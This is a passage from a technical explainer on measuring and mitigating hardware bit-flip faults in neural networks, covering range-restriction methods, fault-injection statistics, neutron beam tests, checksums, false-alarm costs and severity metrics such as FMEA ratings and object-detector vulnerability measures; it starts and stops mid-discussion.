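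The share of critical errors depended on the type of fault, staying below 0.41 for weight faults and below 0.78 for neuron faults. Weight faults mostly made the classifiers label other objects as "car", the class with the most training images, and most of these errors were not critical. Neuron faults mostly produced the label "background", which is always critical when the true object is a road user. Averaging severity across both fault types would therefore understate the harm from neuron faults.

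With every method, the share of remaining errors that were critical was similar to or lower than the share without protection, so no method removed the harmless errors and left the dangerous ones. The most common critical error from weight faults was a pedestrian labelled as a car, and Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 99% of these cases. The most common critical error from neuron faults was a pedestrian labelled as background after one bit flip, and a car labelled as background after ten. The same two methods prevented more than 91% of those errors.

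The exact shares apply only to this test. It contained the same number of images of each class, whereas a camera above a motorway would record many cars and almost no pedestrians. The severities also need not be limited to 0 and 1.

### Do detected errors cost only availability?

Leaving DUEs out of the risk is safe only if a fallback takes over or the network runs again in time. One flip rarely causes a DUE; at most 0.6% of random flips did so in the detection tests. Several flips can produce several huge values, whose sum exceeds the largest number FP32 can represent. With ten weight faults, range restriction cut the DUE rate in ResNet-50 from 0.15 to 0.002, but the rates in VGG-16 and AlexNet were still 0.22 and 0.26 with range restriction. A range check acts only after a layer has finished its calculation, so it cannot prevent an overflow inside that layer.

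If a failed fallback leads to harm, its contribution to the loss is the DUE rate multiplied by the chance that the fallback fails. The table shows this contribution for ten weight faults with range restriction on.

| | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| DUE rate | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Added loss if the fallback fails 1% of the time | 0.0022 | 0.0026 |
| Added loss if the fallback fails 5% of the time | 0.011 | 0.013 |

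The best repair methods leave an SDC rate of about 0.01 or less, so a fallback that fails 1% of the time adds at least a fifth to the loss, and one that fails 5% of the time more than doubles it. Failed fallbacks add proportionally more when errors are weighted by severity. If 41% of wrong labels are dangerous, the highest share suggested by weight faults in the traffic test, an SDC rate of 0.01 contributes 0.0041 to the risk. If every failed fallback is dangerous, AlexNet's DUEs contribute another 0.0026.

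All these figures apply after ten faults have occurred, which is much less likely than a single fault. In the mitigation tests with a single weight fault, the DUE rate in VGG-16 and AlexNet was about 0.03, so a fallback that fails 1% of the time would add 0.0003.

Running the network again helps only with neuron faults, because a weight fault persists and the same image produces the same exception. The system has to reload the weights before rerunning the network, and until then the fallback may have to handle one image after another. The fallback also needs its own copy of its weights, stored in memory that the same fault cannot reach.

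Later work treats DUEs in different ways. In 2023, Geissler and colleagues still described them as less critical, although their new monitor caused some by adding up feature maps that contained huge values, which produced an infinity or NaN in 0.2% to 5.1% of cases. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, counted every DUE as a faulty result and replaced infinities and NaNs with zero. Replacing them keeps the system running but removes the warning. If the repaired output is wrong, the DUE has become an SDC, so the program should at least record the replacement.

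Infinities and NaNs are also only part of what engineers count as DUEs. The 2021 study flipped bits in the numbers a network calculates with, but a real fault can also hit a memory address and crash the program. A safety estimate that counts only infinities and NaNs misses these crashes. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the inputs of individual GPU instructions while the GPU ran language models. The share of runs that crashed or gave a different output rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight, mostly because crashes became more common. This is close to what independent faults would produce, since 1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ is about 0.86.

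In a data centre, a DUE may affect only availability, but the loss can be large. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, where uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours on average.

### Other number formats and other tasks

Geissler and colleagues expected their conclusions to hold for other floating-point formats with eight exponent bits, such as BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tested Ranger on six image networks that use 8-bit integers instead, against an attacker who flips bits deliberately, and found that Ranger made no difference to the attack's success. An integer network already limits each layer's output to the range of its format. In 91% of the layers, Ranger's bounds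 were identical to that range, so a corrupted value could hardly ever exceed them.

Clipping is also less suitable for networks that output a quantity, such as a distance, instead of a label. A classifier is right as long as the correct class has the highest score, even if all the scores are somewhat off. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, point out that a network estimating a quantity also depends on the size of its internal values, so clipping those values can damage the result.

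### Vision transformers

Most newer AI systems use transformers, networks in which a step called attention lets every part of the input influence every other part. In the 2021 study's networks, a filter combines only neighbouring values, so a neuron fault at first affects a small area, whereas attention can spread the fault's effect across the whole image at once.

Syed and colleagues tested DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, two transformers that locate objects in images. Ranger and Clipper protected them poorly because both methods check values after activation functions, the simple operations between layers, and leave the attention calculation largely unchecked. Global Clipper also checks the linear layers inside attention, which multiply their inputs by weights. In DINO-DETR, this reduced faulty detections to nearly 0% for neuron faults and below about 3% for weight faults. Lite-DETR needed a mixture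 of methods that set out-of-range values to zero after activation functions and limited them to Ranger's bounds in the linear layers. This reduced faulty detections from neuron faults from 4.5% to 0.5%.

*FT-Transformer* (2025) combines range restriction inside attention with checksums, which are extra sums that reveal calculation errors. This protection slows the calculation by 13.9% on average.

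*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) applies Clipper's idea to the weights. It replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, and sets the weight to zero if the parity is wrong. Most weights are close to zero, so setting one to zero changes little. Unlike range restriction, this removes the bad weight before it can distort anything. Like any parity check, it misses two bit flips in the same weight.

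### Language models

The older methods do even worse on large language models. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, injected more than 11 million faults into seven such models while the models answered questions and solved maths problems. The researchers counted an answer as SDC only if its meaning was wrong. On average, 2.83% of the faults led to a wrong answer with Ranger, 2.61% with Global Clipper, and 0.25% with FT2, the researchers' own method.

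Much of the improvement comes from checking the right layers. Sun and colleagues found that a layer needs protection if its output reaches the next linear layer without passing through an activation function or a scaling step, either of which would shrink a huge value. Ranger protects none of these layers, and Global Clipper protects only some.

FT2 also reverses the 2021 recommendation to use zero. Even without faults, language models contain a few very large values, some in the thousands. Setting such a value to zero because it is slightly above its bound can ruin the answer, so FT2 sets it to the bound, as Ranger does. FT2 still sets NaNs to zero. This does little damage in most places because a transformer adds a copy of each block's input to its output, which preserves most of the information.

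In the 2021 study, Clipper was far better than Ranger against weight faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet. This contradicts Sun and colleagues, who argue that in image networks, where the bounds are small, it hardly matters whether out-of-range values are set to zero or to the bound. The disagreement probably arises because they injected only neuron faults, for which Ranger and Clipper were much closer in the 2021 study too.

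Finding the bounds is also harder, because a language model's training data are often unavailable and recording the bounds took up to 217.5 hours on one GPU. When Sun and colleagues used bounds from other datasets, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09% to 1.81% even without faults. A single random bit flip in an unprotected model ruined 0.92% to 3.03% of answers. Badly chosen bounds could do far more harm than the faults they protect against, because they affect every answer, while a bit flip affects only the rare answer during which it happens.

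FT2 avoids this problem by taking its bounds from the model's computation of the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer. It doubles these bounds and applies them to the rest of the answer. During the first token, the only protection is replacing NaNs. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because the first token takes less than 9% of the running time and is often an unimportant word such as "the".

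Huang, Di and Li (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, which tested three language models on 13 tasks. They found that models are more vulnerable while reading the prompt and producing the first token than later on. The two results are compatible if the tasks differ. Huang and colleagues included multiple-choice questions, where the first token may be the whole answer. As a remedy, they suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which would also close the gap in FT2.

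RangeGuard, the method of Ko and colleagues, moves the range check into the memory's error correction and needs no bounds from earlier runs of the network's layers. The memory stores each value along with check bits for its range, such as "between 0 and 2". If a bit flip later moves the value into a different range, the memory restores the original range and returns a typical value from it. For example, if a flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, RangeGuard could return 0.5, whereas Ranger would return the layer's upper bound. With this protection, a small Llama model kept its accuracy even when one bit in a million was wrong.

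Ko and colleagues also found that unprotected Llama models lose accuracy at bit error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than ResNet-50 does. They attribute this to the transformer design, but size may explain much of it. The larger of their two Llama models has about 8 billion weights and ResNet-50 has about 26 million, so the same error rate per bit flips roughly 300 times as many bits in the Llama model. Syed and colleagues, who flipped the same number of bits in every network, found that their transformers resisted faults better than the older designs.

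## How are detection and mitigation probabilities measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Engineers measure detection and mitigation probabilities by fault injection. They corrupt values in a running network, often many thousands of times, and count how often the monitor raises an alarm and how often the repair restores the right output. If the sample contains enough harmful faults, the result is accurate for the kind of fault they injected, but real hardware may fail differently. In one comparison with a neutron beam, injecting single bit flips understated the share of dangerous errors by a factor of almost nine.

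### A fault-injection campaign

A typical campaign has six steps:

1. Choose a fault model, which is a rule for what a fault does, such as "flip one random bit in one weight".
2. Pick a random layer, value and bit. For a neuron fault, pick an input as well.
3. Run the network without the fault and record its output.
4. Run it on the same input with the fault, leaving the monitor on and the repair off.
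5. Classify the outcome as benign, DUE or SDC, and note whether the monitor raised an alarm.
6. Repeat the same faults with the repair on.

Suppose 100,000 random flips produce 2,000 wrong labels while the repair is off. The monitor raises an alarm for 1,980 of them, so the detection probability is 99%. With the repair on, 1,940 of these 1,980 labels are correct. The mitigation probability is therefore 98% given detection, or 97% over all harmful faults.

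### How many injections are enough?

These percentages are estimates from a sample. If p is the measured share and n the number of cases behind it, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the detection rate above, n is the 2,000 harmful faults, not the 100,000 injections. The interval runs from 98.6% to 99.4%.

Engineers often use the same formula to plan a campaign. Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, injected 4,160 faults to estimate a rate to within two percentage points at 99% confidence. This number follows from replacing 1.96 with 2.58 and setting p to 0.5, where the interval is widest: 2.58² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 4,160. That many faults is enough for a rough failure rate but may be too few to test a good monitor, because if 2% of them are harmful, the campaign contains only about 83 harmful faults.

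The formula also fails when the monitor misses nothing, because the interval then has zero width. If a monitor misses a share q of harmful faults, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest plausible q, about 3/n, which can serve as the bound instead. Catching all 83 harmful faults in a test therefore supports a claim of only 96.4% detection.

| Detection to be claimed | Harmful faults needed, all detected | Raw injections if 2% are harmful |
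|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | About 15,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 150,000 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 1.5 million |

A single miss raises the requirement for 99.9% to about 4,740 harmful faults, or 237,000 injections.

Engineers can save effort by injecting only faults that are likely to do harm. In the 2021 study, flipping the top exponent bit of a ResNet-50 weight changed the label about 57% of the time, so about 5,300 such flips would yield 3,000 harmful faults. But flips in the other bits caused 0.2% of the wrong labels. A monitor that missed all of those would have an overall detection rate below 99.9% even if it caught every harmful flip in the top bit, so engineers have to test the other bits too.

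*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of injections needed by sorting values into intervals within which a given bit flip has a similar effect. It puts more injections into intervals that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict, then weights the results by how often each interval occurs. For example, if flips do nothing in 90% of the values and corrupt half of the outputs in the other 10%, concentrating injections on that 10% gives the same precision with one nineteenth as many. In tests, the method needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier statistical method.

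The interval formula also assumes that cases are independent. Testing one flipped weight on 1,000 images gives 1,000 results, but they all come from the same fault. Treating them as 1,000 separate faults makes the reported interval far too narrow.

Finally, an average over fault locations can hide one where a fault does far more damage. Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, forced the output channels of a small image network to a fixed value, one at a time. The worst channel fault lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 71.9%, while some others made almost no difference. They could test every channel because there were few, but a random sample of individual bits may miss the worst one.

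### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

More injections cannot correct an unrealistic fault model. Bires and colleagues assume single bit flips and explicitly leave the question of realism aside.

Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, which took more than three million simulator-hours. In each run, they held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 while the GPU executed one of 63 small programs, such as a matrix multiplication. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 in a detected error or a hang.

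Most corrupted values were zeros or had multiple flipped bits, but the pattern depended on where the defect was. Defects in the control logic, which distributes work across the chip, often corrupted 20% to 75% of one GPU processor block's output, mostly by leaving zeros. Defects in the arithmetic units corrupted fewer values. Corrupted values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address, because a GPU processes data in fixed groups. Bit flips affected exponent bits least.

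This is a problem for a range check that engineers have tested only with single flips. The check works well in such tests because most harmful flips produce huge values, usually by changing the exponent. It cannot detect a value that is wrongly zero if zero lies within the bounds, as it did in every layer in the 2021 study. A few zeros do little harm, and Clipper inserts them on purpose. A defect that sets half of a layer's output to zero could do much more damage, and a single-bit campaign never covers this case.

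The simulation covers permanent defects, not particle strikes. Its percentages count corrupted values rather than faults, so one defect that corrupts a large block of memory outweighs thousands that each change one value. The simulation also doesn't measure how often the corruption would change a network's answer. Tung and colleagues recommend that software campaigns draw their errors from the measured patterns for each part of the chip, including the spacing in memory.

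### What neutron beams add

Engineers can measure the effects of particle strikes by putting the real chip in a neutron beam. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues did this with GPUs at facilities in Britain and the United States for *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level. They kept errors below one per thousand program runs so that two strikes would rarely coincide.

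To convert a beam result into a natural failure rate, an engineer divides the number of errors by the total neutrons per square centimetre, then multiplies by the natural neutron rate. For example, 20 errors after 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre gives 20 / 10¹¹ × 13 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, or 2.6 FIT. With only 20 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.0 FIT. Such wide intervals are common because beam time is scarce. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) reports just over fifteen hours of effective beam time on a single GPU, and suggests testing several GPUs in parallel to narrow the intervals.

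Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then tried to reproduce the beam results for YOLOv3, a network that locates objects in images. They injected four kinds of fault into the results of GPU instructions: a single bit flip, a random value, random values across a group of 32 parallel threads, and zeros across such a group. They called an error critical if it changed which objects the network detected. The mixture of all four faults gave a share of critical errors close to that in the beam. Single bit flips alone gave a share 3.5 times lower with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 times lower with 32-bit numbers.

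The close match is encouraging but may partly result from the design of the test. The researchers injected 2,000 faults of each of the four kinds, which may not be equally common in a real chip. They also used only video frames that had already led to critical errors under the beam. The result is strong evidence against relying on single flips in GPU calculations, but weaker evidence that this mixture of faults is right.

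A single bit flip remains a reasonable model for memory without error correction (ECC). With ECC, the remaining errors come largely from the chip's logic. In beam tests of three networks, ECC reduced silent errors by only 14% to 22% and did not reduce the critical ones.

Beam tests also can't locate the particle strike that caused a wrong output, and they don't cover faults in worn or badly manufactured chips. Detailed simulation can trace an error's path, but it is slow. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate of 480,000 hours, or about 55 years, for one matrix-multiplication test. Engineers therefore need both methods to choose a realistic fault model, which they can then use in faster software tests.

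### Why detection needs a false-alarm rate

A monitor that raises an alarm on every image detects 100% of harmful faults but is useless. Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high when faults are rare. A camera that records 30 images per second produces 108,000 per hour, so a monitor that raises a false alarm on one healthy image in 10,000 does so about 11 times an hour, while a real fault might occur once in several years.

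The 3/n bound also applies to false-alarm rates. If a monitor raises no alarm on 1,000 healthy images, the size of the 2021 test set, its false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean more than 300 false alarms an hour. To claim fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours, an engineer needs about 300 hours of fault-free operation without an alarm.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that show this trade-off. They developed them for monitors that look for a network's own mistakes, but the definitions also work for hardware faults. Each situation gets one score for safety and one for progress with the system's task, and the measures compare average scores:

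- **Safety gain** is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety score of a system whose network makes no errors minus the score of the monitored system.
- **Availability cost** is the task score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest case, an undetected error has a safety score of 0 and a false alarm has a task score of 0, while everything else scores 1. Suppose a network gets 100 out of 1,000 images wrong, and an engineer compares two monitors.

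| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Correct labels flagged, out of 900 | 9 | 450 |
| Safety gain | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| Residual hazard | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Availability cost | 0.009 | 0.450 |

The detection rate is the safety gain divided by the share of wrong labels, and the false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct labels. Monitor B detects 95% of wrong labels, compared with 80% for monitor A, but it also rejects 50% of correct labels, compared with 1% for A.

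The scores can also describe the whole system's behaviour. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians and makes an emergency stop when its monitor raises an alarm. The monitor did well when judged image by image, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. They then scored the same 53 drives by collisions and by how long the car kept moving. The safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075, so the monitor prevented only half of the accidents, and the availability cost rose to 0.80. That cost is partly due to the simulation's rules, under which a stopped car never started again, but it shows that a few false alarms can disrupt a whole journey.

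A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another of their tests, a drone looked for an emergency landing site. If the monitor rejected a safe site, there might be no other, and the drone would have to open its parachute wherever it was.

### Checksums on matrix products

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. A checksum tests a multiplication by calculating the sum of its results in a second way that takes much less computation. Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, describe the method for two matrices A and B. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its entries add up to 134. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and the rows of B to 11 and 15. Multiplying these sums in pairs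 and adding the results gives 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134. If a bit flip turns the 22 into 54, the first total becomes 166 and no longer matches the second. Two errors that cancel each other out would go undetected.

Unlike a range check, this method can detect an error that stays within the normal range of values. Hari, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques*, applied it to image networks that use integers. Their full version, with checksums on both the weights and the inputs, detected all the bit flips they injected and left no silent errors in the beam. They estimate that it adds 6% to 23% to running time, compared with 100% for running every computation twice. A simpler version with checksums only on the weights missed every flip in the inputs, because both totals then used the same wrong input. The injection test covered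 a single layer with all inputs and weights set to 1, so it is weak evidence for how the method performs on more varied data.

With integers, the two totals match exactly, so they are easy to compare. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes them differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the engineer has to choose how large a difference triggers an alarm. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) set this threshold for the 16-bit format BF16 by running 20,000 fault-free multiplications and extrapolating to one false alarm per million. At that threshold, the checksum detected 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), short of the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting any data. It detected none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

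The missed mantissa flips matter little if they rarely change the network's answer, but Khosla did not test how often they do. The missed exponent flips are more worrying, though some are also harmless, because a flip that shrinks a number changes the total by no more than the number itself, which can be less than the rounding error. *V-ABFT* (2026) reports 100% detection for flips in the top four exponent bits, with no false alarms in 100,000 trials for each setting. By the 3/n bound, the true rate could still be as high as three false alarms per 100,000 multiplications. Even at Khosla's stricter rate, there would be a false alarm every 5,000 tokens in a language model that needs 200 multiplications per token.

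Khosla's work also shows how much a result can depend on the details of the test. An earlier version compared one total for the whole matrix instead of one per row, and detected 179 of 400 exponent flips. The 95% interval for that result, 39.8% to 49.8%, excludes the later figure of 76% because it accounts for chance in the sample but not for a change in method. In another case, the analysis software counted some results as missed because the difference between the totals was not a finite number, although a non-finite difference is an obvious sign of an error. This understated detection by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

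### Checking with stored test images

Turco and colleagues combine a check that takes little computation and runs on every image with one that takes more and runs only in doubtful cases. The first phase adds up the outputs of each filter layer and raises an alarm if a sum is far above normal. The second phase measures the gap between the two highest class scores. If the gap is small, the system runs a few stored images with known correct outputs, and a wrong result on any of them reveals a fault.

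The test used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with permanent faults in the weights. The first phase caught 98.5% of the wrong labels but only 17.2% of the faults that could cause one. The two figures differ because a few severe faults cause wrong labels for a large share of images, while most harmful faults affect only a few images each. The risk formula should use the first figure if its failure probability is based on wrong labels, and the second if it is based on faults.

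With 21 stored images, the system caught 99.67% of the wrong labels and 92.5% of the harmful faults. But the second phase starts on about 5.5% of all images even when the hardware is healthy, so each stored image adds about 5.5% to the computation. Using all 21 adds about 116%, bringing the total to more than running the network twice, so five stored images are a better compromise.

| Detector | Detected in tests | False alarms | Added cost |
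|---|---|---|---|
| Range check (2021 study) | 98.9% to 100% of wrong labels | None in fault-free tests | Not timed |
| Full integer checksum (Hari and colleagues) | All injected flips in one layer | None from rounding | 6% to 23% of running time |
| BF16 checksum (Khosla) | 76% of single exponent flips | One per million multiplications, by extrapolation | Not timed |
| Two phases, five stored images (Turco and colleagues) | 99.62% of wrong labels, 86.75% of harmful faults | Assumed negligible on healthy hardware | About 28% more computation |

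The detection rates can't be ranked against each other, because each test used different faults and counted different things. A range check is the obvious first choice against memory faults in floating-point image classifiers. Checksums are better suited to errors in the calculation, especially with integers.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tried floating-point checksums on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's hardware tests. The checksums frequently raised alarms on only one of them. Many errors may have been too small to exceed the threshold, or may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The checksums also slowed the chips down, which may have prevented some errors. The test gives no detection rate because the number of errors that occurred is unknown. It also gives no support for assuming that the high detection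 rates from injection tests carry over to defective chips.

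## How should severity be weighted?

The risk formula multiplies each severity by a probability and adds up the results. This works if severity is a quantity, such as the expected number of injuries, but using a rating such as "7 out of 10" can rank failures in the wrong order. Even a correct sum can be low when a catastrophe is possible but rare, so designers should also limit how often the worst failures may occur.

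### Binary weights, classes and quantities

Safety standards differ on what counts as harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the main standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in vehicles of all kinds, counts only harm to people. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment.

The simplest weight is binary, with 1 for a dangerous failure and 0 for any other. The risk is then the rate of dangerous failures, which is easy to measure and understand, but a broken arm counts the same as a death. The 2021 study of image classifiers used binary weights for errors between its clusters of road users.

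Ordered classes, such as "minor", "serious" and "fatal", keep that difference. They show which failure is worse, but not by how much.

A severity expressed as a quantity shows both how often a failure causes harm and how much harm it causes. If one failure in five leads to a crash, and each crash injures 1.5 people on average, the severity is 0.3 injuries per failure. With one unstopped failure per million hours, the risk is 0.3 injuries per million hours. Of the three weights, only this one gives a result in units of harm, but it is also the hardest to obtain. A fault-injection test produces wrong labels, so an engineer needs accident data or a driving simulation to estimate how many injuries they would cause.

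### Why multiplying ratings misleads

Engineers often number severity classes and then calculate with the numbers, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. In the following example, two numberings put minor, serious and fatal harm in the same order, but each gives a different failure the larger risk.

| | Losses per million hours | Class | Risk if classes count 1, 2, 3 | Risk if classes count 1, 2, 10 |
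|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure X | 3 | Serious | 6 | 6 |
| Failure Y | 1.5 | Fatal | 4.5 | 15 |

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and decides which to address first. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a 10 for detection means that the failure is almost impossible to detect in advance. The risk priority number (RPN) is the product:

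RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

This resembles the risk formula, except that it uses ratings instead of probabilities. An occurrence rating of 8 need not mean twice as many failures as a rating of 4, whereas a probability of 0.2 is twice as large as 0.1.

The statistician Donald Wheeler criticises the method on these grounds in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011). The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different RPNs, so very different problems end up with the same score. In one of his examples, two defects score 360. One makes a car hazardous without warning, affects one vehicle in three and has a moderately high chance of being caught before production. The other is cosmetic, equally common and impossible to catch at the design stage.

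The RPN can also rank a nuisance above a deadly failure:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely noticeable defect | 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 | Low |
| Threat to life | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |

The last column shows Action Priority, the method that replaced the RPN in the car industry. In June 2019, the industry associations of the United States (AIAG) and Germany (VDA) published a joint FMEA handbook. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists replacing the RPN with Action Priority among its main changes. The team still assigns three ratings, but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying. Severity influences the result most, followed by occurrence and then detection. If the priority is "high", the team must improve the product or justify in writing why the existing measures are enough. SAE International's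 *J1739* (2021), a US engineering standard, also introduced Action Priority but still allows the RPN.

Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compared the methods on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. A rule to act on every RPN of 100 or more would have skipped 249 of the 3,199 high-priority cases and included 625 low-priority ones. Real products have a different mix of ratings, so these shares don't apply to them. As a safeguard, the older practice also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020).

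Action Priority gives a more sensible order in which to act on failures, but it doesn't measure their risk, so an engineer can't use it as the severity in the formula.

### Why average precision misjudges faults in object detectors

A classifier gives one label per image, so sorting its errors into dangerous and harmless ones is fairly simple. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. A fault can create boxes where there is no object (false positives, or "ghosts") and remove boxes around real objects (false negatives).

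Developers usually grade detectors by average precision (AP). They sort each class's predicted boxes from all images by confidence and work down the list. At each step they compute precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the classes.

Qutub and colleagues show that this score is a poor measure of fault damage. Suppose a detector finds all 1,000 objects in 100 images, and a fault then adds 100 ghosts. AP falls from 100% to about 91% if the ghosts have higher confidence than every real object, but stays at 100% if they have lower confidence, because the detector has then found every object before the ghosts appear in the list. A car may brake for the ghosts in either case. AP is also the same whether all 100 ghosts are in one image or each image contains one, although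 the ghosts affect one video frame in the first case and all 100 in the second.

The experiments showed that AP can overstate or understate the effect of faults. The researchers flipped one random bit per image in three detectors. For YOLOv3 on the street scenes of the Kitti dataset, weight faults cut AP from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only about 3.2% of the images had changed detections. Those images contained many false detections with high confidence, which lowered the score for the whole dataset. For Faster R-CNN on the same dataset, neuron faults lowered AP by less than 0.1%, but 0.7% of the images had silent errors, and in those images the detector lost on average a third of its correct detections.

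Averaging over classes also distorts the score, because a rare class counts as much as a common one. A few ghost detections labelled "tram" could lower the score more than the same number labelled "car".

### Counting corrupted images, then measuring the damage

Qutub and colleagues propose a metric that counts images instead of boxes, the Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection (IVMOD). It has two parts:

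IVMOD_SDC = images with a silent change in the number of ghosts or missed objects / all images

IVMOD_DUE = images whose calculation produced an infinity or NaN / all images

The change is measured against the network's fault-free output, so its ordinary mistakes don't count, as in the 2021 study. To decide which boxes are correct, a matching algorithm pairs them with real objects to maximize total overlap, regardless of confidence. A pair counts only if the overlap is at least half of the combined area and the labels agree.

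In tests with 50,000 bit flips in neurons and 50,000 in weights, IVMOD_SDC, the probability of corruption, was between 0.4% and 1.8% for neuron faults and between 1.5% and 4.2% for weight faults. It counts one extra ghost object the same as 300, and it counts a fault that happens to correct a mistake as an error. Qutub and colleagues therefore measure severity separately, as an average over the corrupted images. The table gives their results for weight faults.

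| Network and dataset | Ghosts added per image | Correct detections lost | Image area covered by ghosts | Area of detected objects left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO (everyday scenes) | 198 | 23.3% | 40.1% | 15.1% |
| YOLOv3, Kitti | 59 | 21.7% | 81.0% | 2.5% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 7 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 42.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, Kitti | 0 | 29.6% | 0.0% | 85.8% |

The number of ghosts does not reliably indicate how much space they block. YOLOv3 produced fewer than a third as many ghosts on Kitti as on COCO, but they covered twice as much of the image. The Kitti ghosts would probably have more effect on a car that plans its path through free space. Faster R-CNN produced no ghosts but stopped detecting objects that were there.

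The averages also don't show the large differences between bits. The figure mentioned earlier, a loss of about 90% of correct detections from a single flip, is for the worst bit positions.

Severity also depends on how long an error lasts. Most driving systems track objects from frame to frame, so they can ignore a ghost object that appears for a thirtieth of a second. A permanent fault may keep the ghost in view long enough for the car to react. To test this, Qutub and colleagues used stuck-at-1 faults, in which a bit always reads 1. They injected 1,000 faults into the neurons of YOLOv3 and 1,000 into its weights, one at a time, while the network processed a 126-frame driving video. They counted an error as persistent if it covered the same or a nearby spot in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames, or half a second of video.

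Scaled to all 32 bits, the rates of persistent ghosts were 1.8% for neuron faults and 3% for weight faults. The ghosts from weight faults covered more than 83% of the image on average. Persistent gaps, where the detector kept missing real objects, were much less common but covered up to about 63% of the area of the correctly detected objects.

Nearly all the weight-fault ghosts came from the top exponent bit. A fault in that bit caused a persistent ghost 96% of the time, and since it is one of 32 bits, it alone accounts for the 3%. Requiring a ghost to cover at least 15% of the image lowered the rate for weight faults only slightly, to 2.9%, but halved the rate for neuron faults to 0.9%. The threshold therefore affects how much more important weight faults look than neuron faults.

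These measurements come from one network and one short video. They also don't measure harm directly, and nobody has established how many injuries a ghost covering 83% of the image causes. The car might stop safely and injure nobody, or brake hard on a motorway and injure several people.

### When a changed answer is still correct

For a language model, the gap between a changed output and a harmful one can be much wider. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured this gap for faults in a shared cache. Many applications put the same instructions before every user's question. To save time, the server processes these instructions once and stores the resulting intermediate values in the key-value cache in memory. Every request then reads the same copy, so one flipped bit can affect thousands of answers.

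The researchers flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit of one cached value in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They repeated this for 30 randomly chosen values and compared the model's answers before and after. Among answers that were correct before the flip, the change rate T is the share that changed and the harm rate h is the share that became wrong, so h/T is the share of changes that were harmful. The table shows the results for the mantissa bit; those for the sign bit were similar.

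| Task | Changed (T) | Became wrong (h) | Harmful share of changes (h/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
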